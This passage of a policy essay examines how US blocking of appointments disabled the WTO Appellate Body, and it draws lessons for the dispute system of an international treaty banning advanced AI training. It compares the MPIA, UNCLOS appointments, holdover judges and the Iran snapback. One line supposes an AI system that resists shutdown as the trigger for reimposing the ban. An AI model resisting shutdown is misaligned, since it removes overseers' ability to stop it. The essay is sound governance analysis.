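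Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, this rule let a losing government veto the ruling against it. The WTO's founders removed that veto by turning the rule around for the most important steps. Under reverse consensus, a decision passes unless every member present opposes it, so a loser would have to persuade the winner to vote against its own victory. Reverse consensus applies when the committee:

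- sets up a panel, at the latest the second time a complainant asks for one;
- adopts a panel's report, which makes the ruling binding;
- adopts a report of the Appellate Body;
- authorises the winner to retaliate if the loser doesn't comply in time.

Governments got a right of appeal on questions of law in return for giving up the veto. The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Under the text, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but reverse consensus doesn't apply to appointments, so one objection is enough to leave a seat empty.

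Once a party appeals, the committee cannot consider the panel's report until the appeal is complete, and the text has no provision for an appeal body that cannot sit. If a member blocks appointments until fewer than three judges remain, nobody can complete an appeal, so the committee cannot adopt the report and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Losing governments can now block a report by appealing it, so they have in effect regained their old veto.

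### How the seats emptied

The United States first objected to individual judges. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, because it disagreed with several rulings he had taken part in. Former members of the body warned that judges who could lose their jobs over their rulings would not be independent. WTO members later filled both seats by consensus.

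In 2017 the Trump administration began blocking every appointment to the Appellate Body. Three seats became vacant that year, two because terms ended and one because a member resigned. In August 2018 the United States refused a second term to Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing of Mauritius, which left the body with three members, as Raja (2018) reported in *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment*. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, and from the next day the body could not hear appeals. The last member, Hong Zhao of China, left when her term ended on 30 November 2020.

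President Biden continued the block, and so has President Trump in his second term. Most other members keep proposing to start the selection process. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Colombia made the 102nd such proposal on 24 November 2026, on behalf of 132 members. More than 25 members spoke in favour, but the United States did not support it, so it failed again.

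The judges served fixed terms, and nobody could replace them while the United States objected. It could therefore disable the appeal body by objecting for about two and a half years, without leaving the WTO or openly defying a ruling.

### The American case

American officials argue that the Appellate Body broke its own rules first. The *Understanding* says twice that rulings cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations in the WTO agreements. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, says these limits are "vital to U.S. sovereignty" because they prevent judges from subjecting the country to rules that Congress never approved. In October 2026, the United States told the other members that it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. In November, it said that the breaches had become systemic and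 that nobody had done anything about them.

Many of the disputed rulings concern trade remedies, the extra duties a country can impose on imports that are unfairly cheap or arrive in a damaging surge. *U.S. continues block of Appellate Body appointments*, a trade-press report from before the body stopped working, lists antidumping duties, subsidies, safeguards and technical standards among the American complaints. St. James adds Brazil's successful case against American cotton subsidies in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*.

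The best-known dispute is over a method of calculating antidumping duties called "zeroing". Suppose a foreign company charges $100 for a machine at home and exports one to the United States for $90 and another for $110. Its average export price equals its home price. An authority that uses zeroing counts $10 of dumping on the first machine and zero, instead of minus $10, on the second. It finds $10 of dumping on $200 of sales and can charge a 5% duty. The WTO's antidumping agreement does not mention zeroing, and it requires panels to accept a national authority's interpretation if it is one of several that the text permits. The Appellate Body nevertheless ruled repeatedly against American zeroing. The United States considered this a new rule that it had never accepted in negotiations.

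The US Trade Representative set out other complaints, about procedure, in a report in February 2020. The *Understanding* says that appeals should take 60 days and "in no case" more than 90, but the Appellate Body often took longer without the parties' agreement. An appeal about European subsidies for Airbus lasted from October 2016 to May 2018. Its members also finished hearing cases after their terms had ended, under a working rule the body had written itself. The Trade Representative also accused the body of re-examining panels' findings of fact, giving opinions on points it did not need to decide, and treating its past rulings as precedents that panels had to follow.

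The United States has not listed the changes that would end the block. It said in April 2026 that members must first consider whether a reformed system is achievable. It also objects to the monthly proposal to refill the seats, which it says would "restore the conditions that produced those problems".

### How other members and scholars answer

Colombia, speaking for the 132 members, answers that filling vacancies is a legal duty and that talks about reform do not suspend it. The text supports Colombia, but nobody can enforce the duty because only the blocked committee can make the appointments.

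Other governments tried to meet the American objections. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have reaffirmed the 90-day limit, ruled out unnecessary opinions and stated that past rulings were not binding precedents. The United States rejected it that December, arguing that repeating the rules would not help until members understood why the judges had ignored them. In 2020 Hillman, the former Appellate Body member, proposed adopting Walker's principles and adding a committee to check that the judges followed them.

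Defenders of the body respond to the charge of overreach by noting that the *Understanding* also tells adjudicators to "clarify" the agreements. When a text is ambiguous, the losing side can always describe the judges' interpretation as a new obligation. Defenders also argue that zeroing violates the antidumping agreement's requirement of a "fair comparison" between export and home prices, because it ignores half the sales. Three-quarters of the members could also have overruled the body by adopting an official interpretation of the agreement. But WTO members have never used that power and almost never vote, so the United States had little chance of correcting a ruling that way.

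The American complaint about deadlines is the easiest to accept, because the 90-day limit is clear. The complaint about overreach is partly a disagreement over how judges should read unclear texts. In 2020 the economist Chad Bown and the journalist Soumaya Keynes traced the conflict mainly to rulings that limited America's use of trade remedies. But the block prevents appeals on every subject, including appeals between countries that have no quarrel with the United States.

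The loss of the appeal body hasn't removed the rulings that the United States dislikes. Panels still treat the body's past decisions as implicitly authoritative, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. The United States can now avoid enforcement of those interpretations by appealing, but it hasn't persuaded panels to abandon them.

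### One appeal into the void

A dispute over American clean-energy subsidies shows what happens to a country that wins its case. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave renewable-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used only American steel and iron and a minimum share of American-made components. That share started at 40% and was due to rise to 55% for most projects. China complained in March 2024, and the committee set up a panel that September. The panel reported on 30 January 2026, 16 months later, although the rules allow nine.

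Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes the ruling. The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke three WTO agreements. Its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals, because it considered China's economic practices immoral. The panel rejected this for several reasons:

- American ministers and senators had promoted the law as economic policy, not in moral terms.
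- A project that used foreign steel still received the ordinary credit and lost only the bonus, which would be odd if the steel were morally objectionable.
- The rule also excluded steel from countries such as Japan and Canada, which the United States did not accuse of anything.

The United States appealed on 23 February. The next day the committee's chair removed adoption of the report from the agenda, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. At the same meeting the United States blocked Appellate Body appointments for the 95th time, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. China said it was disappointed, and the United States replied that the panel had missed an opportunity to deal with China's domination of important industries.

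The case had gone no further when Naidu wrote in July. China had a report in its favour, but the United States had no duty to act on it and China had no authority to retaliate. The credit for electric cars, one of those China originally challenged, disappeared only because Congress ended it in a 2025 tax law.

Being able to appeal into the void may also affect how governments argue. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, thought an environmental defence would have been more plausible, but that the Trump administration did not want to defend President Biden's climate policy. Naidu observes that the quality of the defence matters less when a government can keep its measure whatever the panel decides.

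### How many rulings are in limbo

WTO figures for appeals into the void differ. Jorge Castro, director of the WTO's legal affairs division, put the number at 25, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (September 2026). It is unclear from the article what he was counting. In July, Naidu put the number at more than 30, citing the WTO's website. The higher figure may include appeals that were already pending when the appeal body stopped working in December 2019.

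Countries other than the United States also file such appeals. Naidu calculates that developing countries, including China, India and Indonesia, account for more than half of them. The European Union complains that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding and impartial two-stage process since 11 December 2019. Yet the EU and Indonesia each appealed after a panel ruled against EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel in October 2025. The EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to join an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals instead.

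### What still works

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, says it is a "myth" that the system no longer functions, though she concedes people are right to worry about appeals into the void. By October 2026, members had brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). If that count starts in December 2019, members have brought about eight cases a year, compared with more than twenty a year in the WTO's first quarter-century.

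A member can refuse the first request for a panel but not the second, so one member still cannot prevent a panel from starting work. In July 2026, the EU objected when Russia asked for a panel on the EU's carbon border charge, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that Russia asked again in September and got its panel. In November, the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs.

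Some governments that lose a case also accept the ruling. Okonjo-Iweala said in March 2026 that members had started 22 disputes in the previous two years, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In the same period, the committee adopted five panel reports that nobody had appealed, and governments settled eight disputes. For the year to September 2026, Castro gives figures of four appeals into the void, three resolutions and three settlement agreements.

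Governments can use an unadopted report as a starting point for talks. A panel reported in July 2026 on China's complaint about Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles, and both countries have asked the committee not to consider the report until 17 December. In April, India and Taiwan, which participates in the WTO as Chinese Taipei, got a similar postponement in a dispute over technology tariffs. The committee can still adopt the report in the tariff dispute by reverse consensus later, unless India or Taiwan appeals first.

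Under these conditions, the winner may settle for less than the panel said it was owed, because the losing government can threaten to appeal into the void. Small countries were already in a weak position because their markets are too small for retaliation to hurt a large economy. Naidu points out that restoring the Appellate Body would not change that.

### The reform talks

In June 2022 trade ministers gave themselves until the end of 2024 to restore a working dispute system, but they missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, reports that positions have moved closer only on improving developing countries' access to the system, and that differences remain even on that. Members consulted in 2025 still considered reform a priority but wanted to wait until after the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. That conference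 produced no meaningful result on reform.

The committee's new chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, restarted the talks on 23 June 2026, as Kanth (2026) reported in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*. So far they have been mostly information sessions. The second, on 27 October, covered other ways to resolve disputes and making panel reports final. The third, on 24 November, covered access for developing countries. In early October, the WTO's General Council met for two days without agreeing on any reform, according to McLoone (2026) in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

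Making panel reports final would stop parties from blocking them by appealing to a body that has no judges. The committee would adopt every report by reverse consensus, and members would not need to agree on judges for a permanent body. But no second set of judges could correct a panel's mistakes, as the Appellate Body did in the hormone dispute. Different panels could also interpret the same rule differently, which would matter more in a system with hundreds of cases than in one with a few. The African Group of WTO members wants to restore a two-stage system, with a panel and then an appeal.

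Any change to the *Understanding* also requires consensus, so a single member can block such a change as easily as it blocked the appointments. Most governments still want to keep consensus because it also protects them from rules they dislike. According to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), the consensus requirement has blocked 12 attempts to add an investment agreement to the WTO's rules, even though 131 members support it. India was the only objector at least once.

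### What would carry over to an AI ban

If an AI treaty required consensus to appoint judges and suspended every ruling under appeal, a government that planned to break the ban could start blocking appointments years before anyone complained. Drafters could easily repeat the WTO's combination of these two rules because each looks reasonable on its own. Governments want a say in who judges them, and it seems fair not to enforce a ruling that might be wrong.

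A drafter therefore needs a default rule for what happens to the ban if the appeal body cannot act. The WTO has no explicit default rule, but in practice the losing side keeps the measure it was defending. The table shows how that would work under an AI treaty with the same provisions.

| Panel's finding | Who appeals | Result while nobody can hear the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A country lifted its ban unlawfully | That country | Its ban stays lifted |
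| A country used a research exception to train a prohibited system | That country | The training continues |
| The treaty council is unlawfully delaying a decision to lift the ban | The council, or members that want the ban to continue | The ban continues |

The first two results are dangerous, and the third could deprive people of useful systems indefinitely.

The trading system can survive such results because its obligations are reciprocal and most losses are financial. A government that breaks its promises on tariffs can expect others to raise theirs, and the two sides can later negotiate them back down by exchanging concessions, roughly as Europe and the United States did over hormone-treated beef. Neither retaliation in kind nor later concessions would work well for an AI ban. A country that answered a prohibited training run with one of its own would add to the danger, and trade concessions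 could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Economic pressure would have to work before the other country finished training its system.

An AI tribunal would have fewer chances to annoy member countries. The 56 examples of overreach come from two decades of frequent litigation, whereas an AI treaty might produce one serious dispute every few years. But each ruling would matter far more, and a country that lost its lead in AI because of one might immediately object to the next appointment. The United States can protect its industries with tariffs while the Appellate Body is empty. It has no similar defence against an unsafe AI system trained in another country, so it would have more reason to want a working AI tribunal, unless it expected to be accused itself.

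The American complaints are useful to drafters even if the block is a disproportionate response. A deadline that judges regularly miss gives an unhappy government a fair complaint, so an AI treaty should set one that a tribunal can meet in a technical case and specify what happens if it doesn't. Members also need a practical way to correct an interpretation they think is wrong, such as a voting procedure they expect to use. Otherwise a government that objects to the tribunal's definition of a prohibited system may conclude, as the United States did, that its only remedy is to stop the tribunal from sitting.

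## Appeal systems that one state cannot block

The United States was able to empty the WTO's Appellate Body because each appointment needs the consent of every member. An AI treaty with the same rule would give every member that power, and having more members would make it more likely that one of them used it.

### How often consensus fails

Suppose each of *N* members blocks an appointment with probability *p*, independently of the others. One member lets it through with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Consensus therefore fails with probability

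*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

| Members | Chance that each one blocks | Chance that consensus fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% |
| 35 | 1% | 30% |
| 166 (the WTO) | 1% | 81% |
| 166 (the WTO) | 0.03% | 5% |

On this model, the WTO could expect to fill 95% of its vacancies only if each member blocked about one appointment in 3,000.

Governments don't decide independently of one another or of their own past decisions. If each WTO member had decided afresh every month, with a 1% chance of objecting, about 19 of the 102 proposals to refill the Appellate Body would have passed. None did, because the same government objected every time. The EU and its 27 member states also take a single position, which leaves at most 139 independent positions and lowers the chance of at least one objection from 81% to 75%. When members tend to object to the same candidates, the formula overstates the risk.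 In the extreme case, where all 166 object on the same occasions, consensus fails only 1% of the time.

The formula may understate the risk when two members are rivals. Suppose the United States and China each block 30% of appointments to an AI tribunal. If they decide independently, consensus fails 51% of the time. If each objects only to candidates the other likes, it fails 60% of the time. Adding 164 members who never object would change neither figure. A small treaty is therefore safer only if its members are unlikely to block appointments, and MIRI's draft treaty would begin with the United States and China, the two governments with the most reason to block them.

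The risk of a blocked appointment also grows with the number of vacancies. A tribunal with seven seats and four-year terms needs seven appointments every four years. If two rival states each independently blocked 30% of appointments, the chance of filling all seven seats would be less than 1%.

Majority voting prevents a single state from blocking a decision. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect judges of the International Court of Justice by absolute majority, with no veto. Britain lost its seat on the court in 2017 and Russia in 2023, although both are permanent members of the Security Council. But majority voting cannot resolve a disagreement in a treaty between only two states, and in a larger treaty a government that expected to be in the minority might refuse to join.

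### An appeal system for willing members

In April 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and 15 other WTO members set up their own appeal system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They did not need American consent, because Article 25 of the WTO's rules on disputes lets two governments agree to arbitration. The WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) bars participants from appealing disputes with one another to the WTO's Appellate Body while that body cannot hear cases.

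Once the WTO has set up a panel for such a dispute, the two governments have 60 days to sign an arbitration agreement. The panel gives its report to the parties before circulating it to other members, and during that interval either party can have the proceedings suspended. That party then has 20 days to appeal. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the appeal, which covers only questions of law. The parties ask them to rule within 90 days. The award binds both sides without a vote by the WTO's members, so nobody can block it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can ask in the usual way for permission to retaliate.

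The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian antidumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. They upheld three of the panel's findings against Colombia and reversed one. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, notes that they took 74 days, whereas the Appellate Body's last 20 appeals took 360 days on average. He concludes that the system worked, but he is not a neutral judge of it, since *The Second MPIA Appeal* (2025) lists him as one of the three arbitrators. *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) reports that the dispute continued into 2025, when a panel was considering whether Colombia had complied.

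The second appeal concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. The arbitrators ruled partly for the EU on 21 July 2025, about three months after it appealed, according to World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China*. There appears to have been no third appeal. The MPIA had 61 members in March 2026, counting each EU country separately. Cambodia became the 62nd in September, and the members now account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

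There have been only two appeals in six years, and *No Small Fry?* (2026), an article on the Colombian case, doubts that there is enough evidence to tell whether the MPIA will preserve the right to appeal. EIN Presswire reported that the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, responded to such doubts in March 2026 by saying that the number of appeals matters less than members' commitment not to appeal into the void. The record up to 2023 supports her. Pauwelyn counted eight disputes between participants in which the WTO had set up a panel, and the parties signed the arbitration agreement on time in all eight. Canada and China have since agreed to use the system in cases against each other.

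The MPIA's main weakness is that governments can stay out of it. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) does not list the United States, India or Indonesia as participants. In November 2025 the EU appealed a dispute with Indonesia to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear it. The following February, the EU said it would give more detail once "an appeal instance becomes available", according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). Governments outside the MPIA can still agree to arbitrate individual disputes. The EU and Indonesia did so in June 2026 for any further proceedings in a separate dispute, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). But an AI treaty could not rely on voluntary arbitration, because the governments whose decisions most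 needed review would be the least likely to agree to it.

The MPIA also keeps the consensus rule for choosing its ten arbitrators. The EU and its member states count as one participant, so 35 governments must agree. If each had a 1% chance of blocking, consensus would fail about 30% of the time. A blocked renewal would do less damage than at the Appellate Body, because the text sets no date on which an arbitrator has to leave, so the existing ten would carry on. The participants planned to begin renewing the pool two years after they formed it in July 2020. They took almost five, but the system still had arbitrators during the delay. In June 2025 they replaced four arbitrators and reappointed one, having picked the five seats at random, according to *MPIA Update* (2025).

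### Appointments by an outsider

A treaty can let someone else choose the judges if governments cannot agree on them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does this for its arbitration tribunals, which normally have five members. Each side appoints one member, and the two sides have 60 days to agree on the other three. After that, either side can ask the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a permanent court in Hamburg, to make the remaining appointments. The president also appoints a member for a government that refuses to name its own. According to the text reproduced by IMOA, a Philippine institute for maritime affairs, if the president comes from one of the countries in dispute, a senior colleague from outside those countries makes the appointments instead.

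China tested this procedure by refusing to take part in a case that the Philippines brought in January 2013 about China's claims in the South China Sea. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* describes China's position as one of "non-acceptance and non-participation". The Philippines named one arbitrator, and the president of the Hamburg court appointed the other four. Wolters Kluwer's *Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal issues landmark interpretation of UNCLOS* explains that the tribunal held that China's absence did not deprive it of jurisdiction. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled mostly for the Philippines. Under the WTO's rule for appointing appeal judges, China could have prevented any ruling by withholding its consent.

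A ruling can be easier to attack when an outsider appoints the arbitrators. China criticised the choice of arbitrators in the South China Sea case, partly because the president who chose four of them was Japanese, and Japan has its own maritime dispute with China. Ward, in *The significance of The South China Sea Arbitration*, thinks nobody can seriously criticise the choice, since all were leading experts. In 2024, Russia objected to the tribunal in a case about detained Ukrainian naval vessels, after a later president appointed replacement arbitrators at Ukraine's request. The tribunal took 61 pages to deal with that objection in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Objection to the Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal*.

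The method has nevertheless worked between hostile states. After the hostage crisis, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in 1981 with three American members, three Iranian members and three from other countries. When the two sides could not agree on the neutral members, a Dutch judge acting as the outside authority chose them. In 1984 two Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague, and hearings stopped for some months. But the tribunal resumed work and has dealt with nearly 4,000 cases. It helped that awards to Americans came from Iranian money in a special account, so Iran could not defeat an award by refusing to pay.

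WTO panels still sit because of their appointment rule, even though the United States is subject to them too. If the two sides cannot agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose. But WTO members select the director-general by consensus, and the post was empty for six months from September 2020, partly because the United States opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's appointment until President Biden took office. An AI treaty that gave appointments to an official would therefore need a way to fill that official's post. It could list two or three existing office-holders, such as the presidents of international courts, with the next on the list acting if the one before was missing or came from a country in the dispute.

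### Judges who stay until somebody replaces them

A government cannot empty a court by blocking new appointments if judges stay in office until their successors arrive. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* contains this rule for the tribunal's 21 judges, and the same rule applies to judges of the International Court of Justice. The Appellate Body had no such rule. With one, six of the seven judges in office at the start of 2017 could have stayed, and any three of them could have continued to hear appeals. Only the seventh, who resigned, would have needed replacing.

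Letting judges stay in office until they are replaced does not help with the first appointments. If the United States and China never agreed on an AI tribunal's original judges, there would be no judges to stay on. The rule also becomes less effective over time, as judges die, fall ill or resign. And it gives a government a new reason to block successors, since doing so keeps a judge it likes in office. That judge may feel grateful to the government, or appear to. Limiting the extension to two years would reduce this problem, provided an outside authority then had to fill the seat.

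An appeal body also needs money for salaries, staff and premises, which one state may be able to block. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until other members accepted a tight limit on spending for the Appellate Body. The MPIA's arbitrators are vulnerable in the same way, because their fees come from the WTO's regular budget and WTO staff assist them. Members of an AI treaty could pay several years' costs in advance into a fund that no single member could freeze.

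### Making the first ruling final

The simplest way to deal with an empty appeal body is to remove the right of appeal while it is empty. The treaty could make a panel's ruling final if fewer than three appeal judges are in office when the panel issues it. A government that expected to lose could then no longer escape by emptying the appeal body, because the panel's ruling against it would be final immediately.

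The date in that clause matters because, if the treaty counted the judges when somebody appealed, a government that had just won could make its victory final by persuading a judge to resign. The MPIA uses a similar test, counting the Appellate Body's members on the day the panel gives its final report to the parties.

Having no one to correct a panel's mistakes matters more when the ruling might end an AI ban. In the fries case, the arbitrators disagreed with one of the four findings that Colombia appealed, which gives some idea of what is lost without an appeal. A panel that knew its ruling would be final might take more care, but it would still have the same experts and blind spots.

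The rule also gives a government that expects panels to favour it a reason to block appeal judges, because doing so could protect its victories. The treaty could discourage this by suspending a government's right to appeal for two years after it blocked an appointment, even if other governments later filled the seat. But the treaty would have to define blocking carefully, because a government can object to a bad candidate in good faith.

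### Reversing the vote

Reverse consensus already protects panel rulings at the WTO unless someone appeals. The UN has applied the same idea to people under sanctions. Anyone on the Security Council's list of associates of al-Qaeda and Islamic State can ask an independent official, the Ombudsperson, to review the listing. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the person and reports to a committee of the council's 15 members.

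Until 2011, the committee could remove somebody only if all 15 members agreed. Since then, a recommendation to remove somebody takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all 15 members vote to keep the person on the list. If they are divided, any member can refer the case to the full Security Council, and the sanctions stay in place until it decides. In the procedure's first decade, the governments used neither method to overturn a recommendation, and several dozen people came off the list. One was Yassin Abdullah Kadi, the businessman whose lawsuits had helped expose the old procedure's unfairness.

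It is harder to block the Ombudsperson than a committee, but still possible. A permanent member could refer a case to the Security Council and then veto removal from the sanctions list. The UN also took about eleven months to replace the Ombudsperson who left in August 2017, and nobody could make recommendations during that time.

The same rule would work well for choosing judges under an AI treaty. An independent committee would nominate a candidate, who would take the seat unless every member government objected. But the rule would be dangerous for deciding whether to lift the ban. If a technical body recommended lifting it, a single government that wanted to build the banned AI could make the recommendation take effect by refusing to object, even if all the others objected.

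Restrictions can also return automatically. In July 2015, after Iran made a deal to limit its nuclear programme, the Security Council agreed in Resolution 2231 to end most UN sanctions once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. The sanctions ended in January 2016. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them if Iran broke the deal, so the resolution included a "snapback". Any state taking part in the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could not prevent their return because it could only block that vote.

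France, Germany and Britain used the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which needed nine votes to pass. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

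Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, they joined Iran in telling the UN that the resolution had expired and the old sanctions were no longer in force. The EU had already restored its own sanctions. The snapback gave willing governments a legal basis to act, but it could not make Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, cooperate.

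Governments can also disagree about who may start a snapback. The United States tried to start one in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen council members denied that it still had the right, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

An AI treaty could include a snapback clause for a ban that its council has lifted. If a member reported that a system had resisted shutdown, the ban would return in 30 days unless the council voted to keep it lifted. This would favour caution, at least for systems nobody had built yet, but any one member could bring the ban back. If 166 governments each had a 1% chance of doing so without good reason in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 81%. Requiring three governments to act together, or one government and the treaty's technical body, would reduce that risk considerably.

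### What happens to the ban if nobody can hear the appeal

Even a well-designed appeal body might be unable to sit for reasons such as a war, a boycott or a lack of money, so the treaty would still need a default rule. The rule would be needed if, for example, a panel ruled on whether the council was right to lift the ban and the losing government appealed to a body with no judges.

| Default rule | If the panel approved the lift | If the panel rejected the lift | Who gains by blocking the appeal body |
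|---|---|---|---|
| The ban continues | The ban continues | The ban continues | A state that wants the ban kept, perhaps because a rival would build first |
| The lift takes effect | The ban ends | The ban ends | A state whose developers are ready to build |
| The panel's ruling becomes final | The ban ends | The ban continues | A state that expects the panel to rule its way |
| The ban continues for up to a year, then the panel's ruling becomes final | The ban ends within a year | The ban continues | A state that wants the ban kept, but it gains a year at most |

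If the ban stays in force while the appeal body is empty, the state that is behind in AI has the strongest motive to block appointments. Suppose American developers could finish a powerful system a year before Chinese ones. China might then prefer an empty appeal body to a fair ruling that the conditions for lifting the ban were met. If China were ahead, the United States would have the same temptation. The blocking government could find fault with each candidate without saying that it wanted the ban to last forever, and the delay would harm patients waiting for a treatment.

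If the lift takes effect, the state in the lead gains instead, even if a panel has just found the lift unlawful. Its developers might finish the system before the other members restore the appeal body. That makes this the worst of the four rules for anyone who thinks a wrong lift could be irreversible.

Making the panel's ruling final is fairer because a government cannot be sure beforehand whether blocking appeals will help it, though it can often guess. A government has less to fear from losing the right to appeal if it knows that the evidence strongly favours it or that the available panel members share its views.

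The rule with a one-year limit seems the best compromise. It gives the members time to appoint judges while the ban still protects everybody, and it prevents one state from making the ban permanent by keeping the court empty. An outside authority should fill vacancies within, say, 60 days, so that the year rarely runs out. Someone who expects that wrongly lifting the ban would kill everyone would still reject the limit and accept that a state lagging behind might then keep the ban in force for decades.

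These defaults should cover only disputes about ending the ban, because findings of cheating should take effect at once, even if nobody can hear an appeal.

### Would a powerful state obey?

A government that cannot block a court may ignore it or leave the treaty. Defenders of consensus can argue that blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body let the United States resist rulings it disliked without leaving the organization. On this view, an AI court that neither the United States nor China could block would collapse after its first important ruling against either country.

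There is good evidence for this view. China's ambassador in London called the South China Sea case "a political farce under the cloak of law", and China kept its claims. When the International Court of Justice decided in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's case about American support for rebels, the United States stopped taking part. It lost in 1986 and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Japan left the whaling commission a few years after losing to Australia.

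But powerful states often comply in part while denying that they have to. In 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship sailing under the Dutch flag, and refused to take part in either of the two cases the Netherlands brought. The Hamburg court ordered Russia to release the ship and crew. Russia let the crew leave within weeks and the ship the next year, but said it did so under its own laws. An arbitration tribunal later awarded about €5.4 million in damages, and in 2019 Russia settled by paying €2.7 million. China remains in the law of the sea convention. It also joined the MPIA voluntarily and defended itself before the MPIA's arbitrators.

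A court that no state can block can do better than a blockable one even if governments disobey some of its rulings. Suppose governments block an appeal body in 80% of serious disputes and obey every ruling in the other 20%. A court that always rules will settle more disputes as long as governments obey more than one ruling in five. A ruling can also matter when the loser ignores it. If a court finds that a country is training a prohibited system, the countries that make advanced chips have a shared finding and a legal reason to stop supplying that country. Without a ruling, each must decide alone whether to believe the accuser.

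Leaving the treaty is a more serious danger than ignoring the court, because a state that ignores a ruling may still let inspectors into its data centres, while a state that leaves can expel them. Suppose a court that no state could block raised the chance that a major power would leave within ten years from 5% to 15%. The court would then be worth having only if its rulings did more to prevent a catastrophe than the inspections did, and early on they probably would not.

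Judges can make leaving less attractive by giving governments some room to interpret the rules. In the fries case, the arbitrators asked whether someone using the normal methods of interpretation could have reached Colombia's reading of the antidumping agreement, even if the arbitrators themselves would have chosen a different one. This responded to the American complaint that the Appellate Body had ignored permissible readings when it ruled against zeroing. The approach has not brought the United States into the MPIA, and *No Small Fry?* argues that it contradicts itself. Sumana and Van den Bossche, a former Appellate Body member, see a risk in trying too hard to satisfy critics, and conclude in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025) that many of the proposed reforms would weaken appeals.

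An AI tribunal could give governments discretion over how they inspect their own data centres or punish their own developers. It would have to allow less discretion over what counts as a prohibited system, because one government's lenient definition would endanger people everywhere. A powerful state would also resent losing on this question most.

If the United States or China refused to sign a treaty with a court that no single state could block, the other members should probably give up the court before giving up the default rule, which keeps the ban in force during disputes. A treaty with inspections and the default rule but no appeal would still restrain both countries. It would risk keeping the ban too long, but negotiators could limit that risk by requiring the council to vote every few years on lifting it. A treaty with an elaborate court and no default rule could leave a government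 free to build banned AI systems once it had blocked enough appointments of judges to stop the court from hearing cases.

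## What AI ban proposals and existing AI law provide

Most draft AI treaties do not send disputes to a court. Two detailed drafts linked to the research group MIRI send them to a council of governments, and an older draft leaves governments to negotiate. EU law lets AI developers challenge many decisions in court, but the EU has no ban on general autonomous AI for a court to rule on.

### A council of fifteen governments

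*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval from a new international agency for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. It is published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

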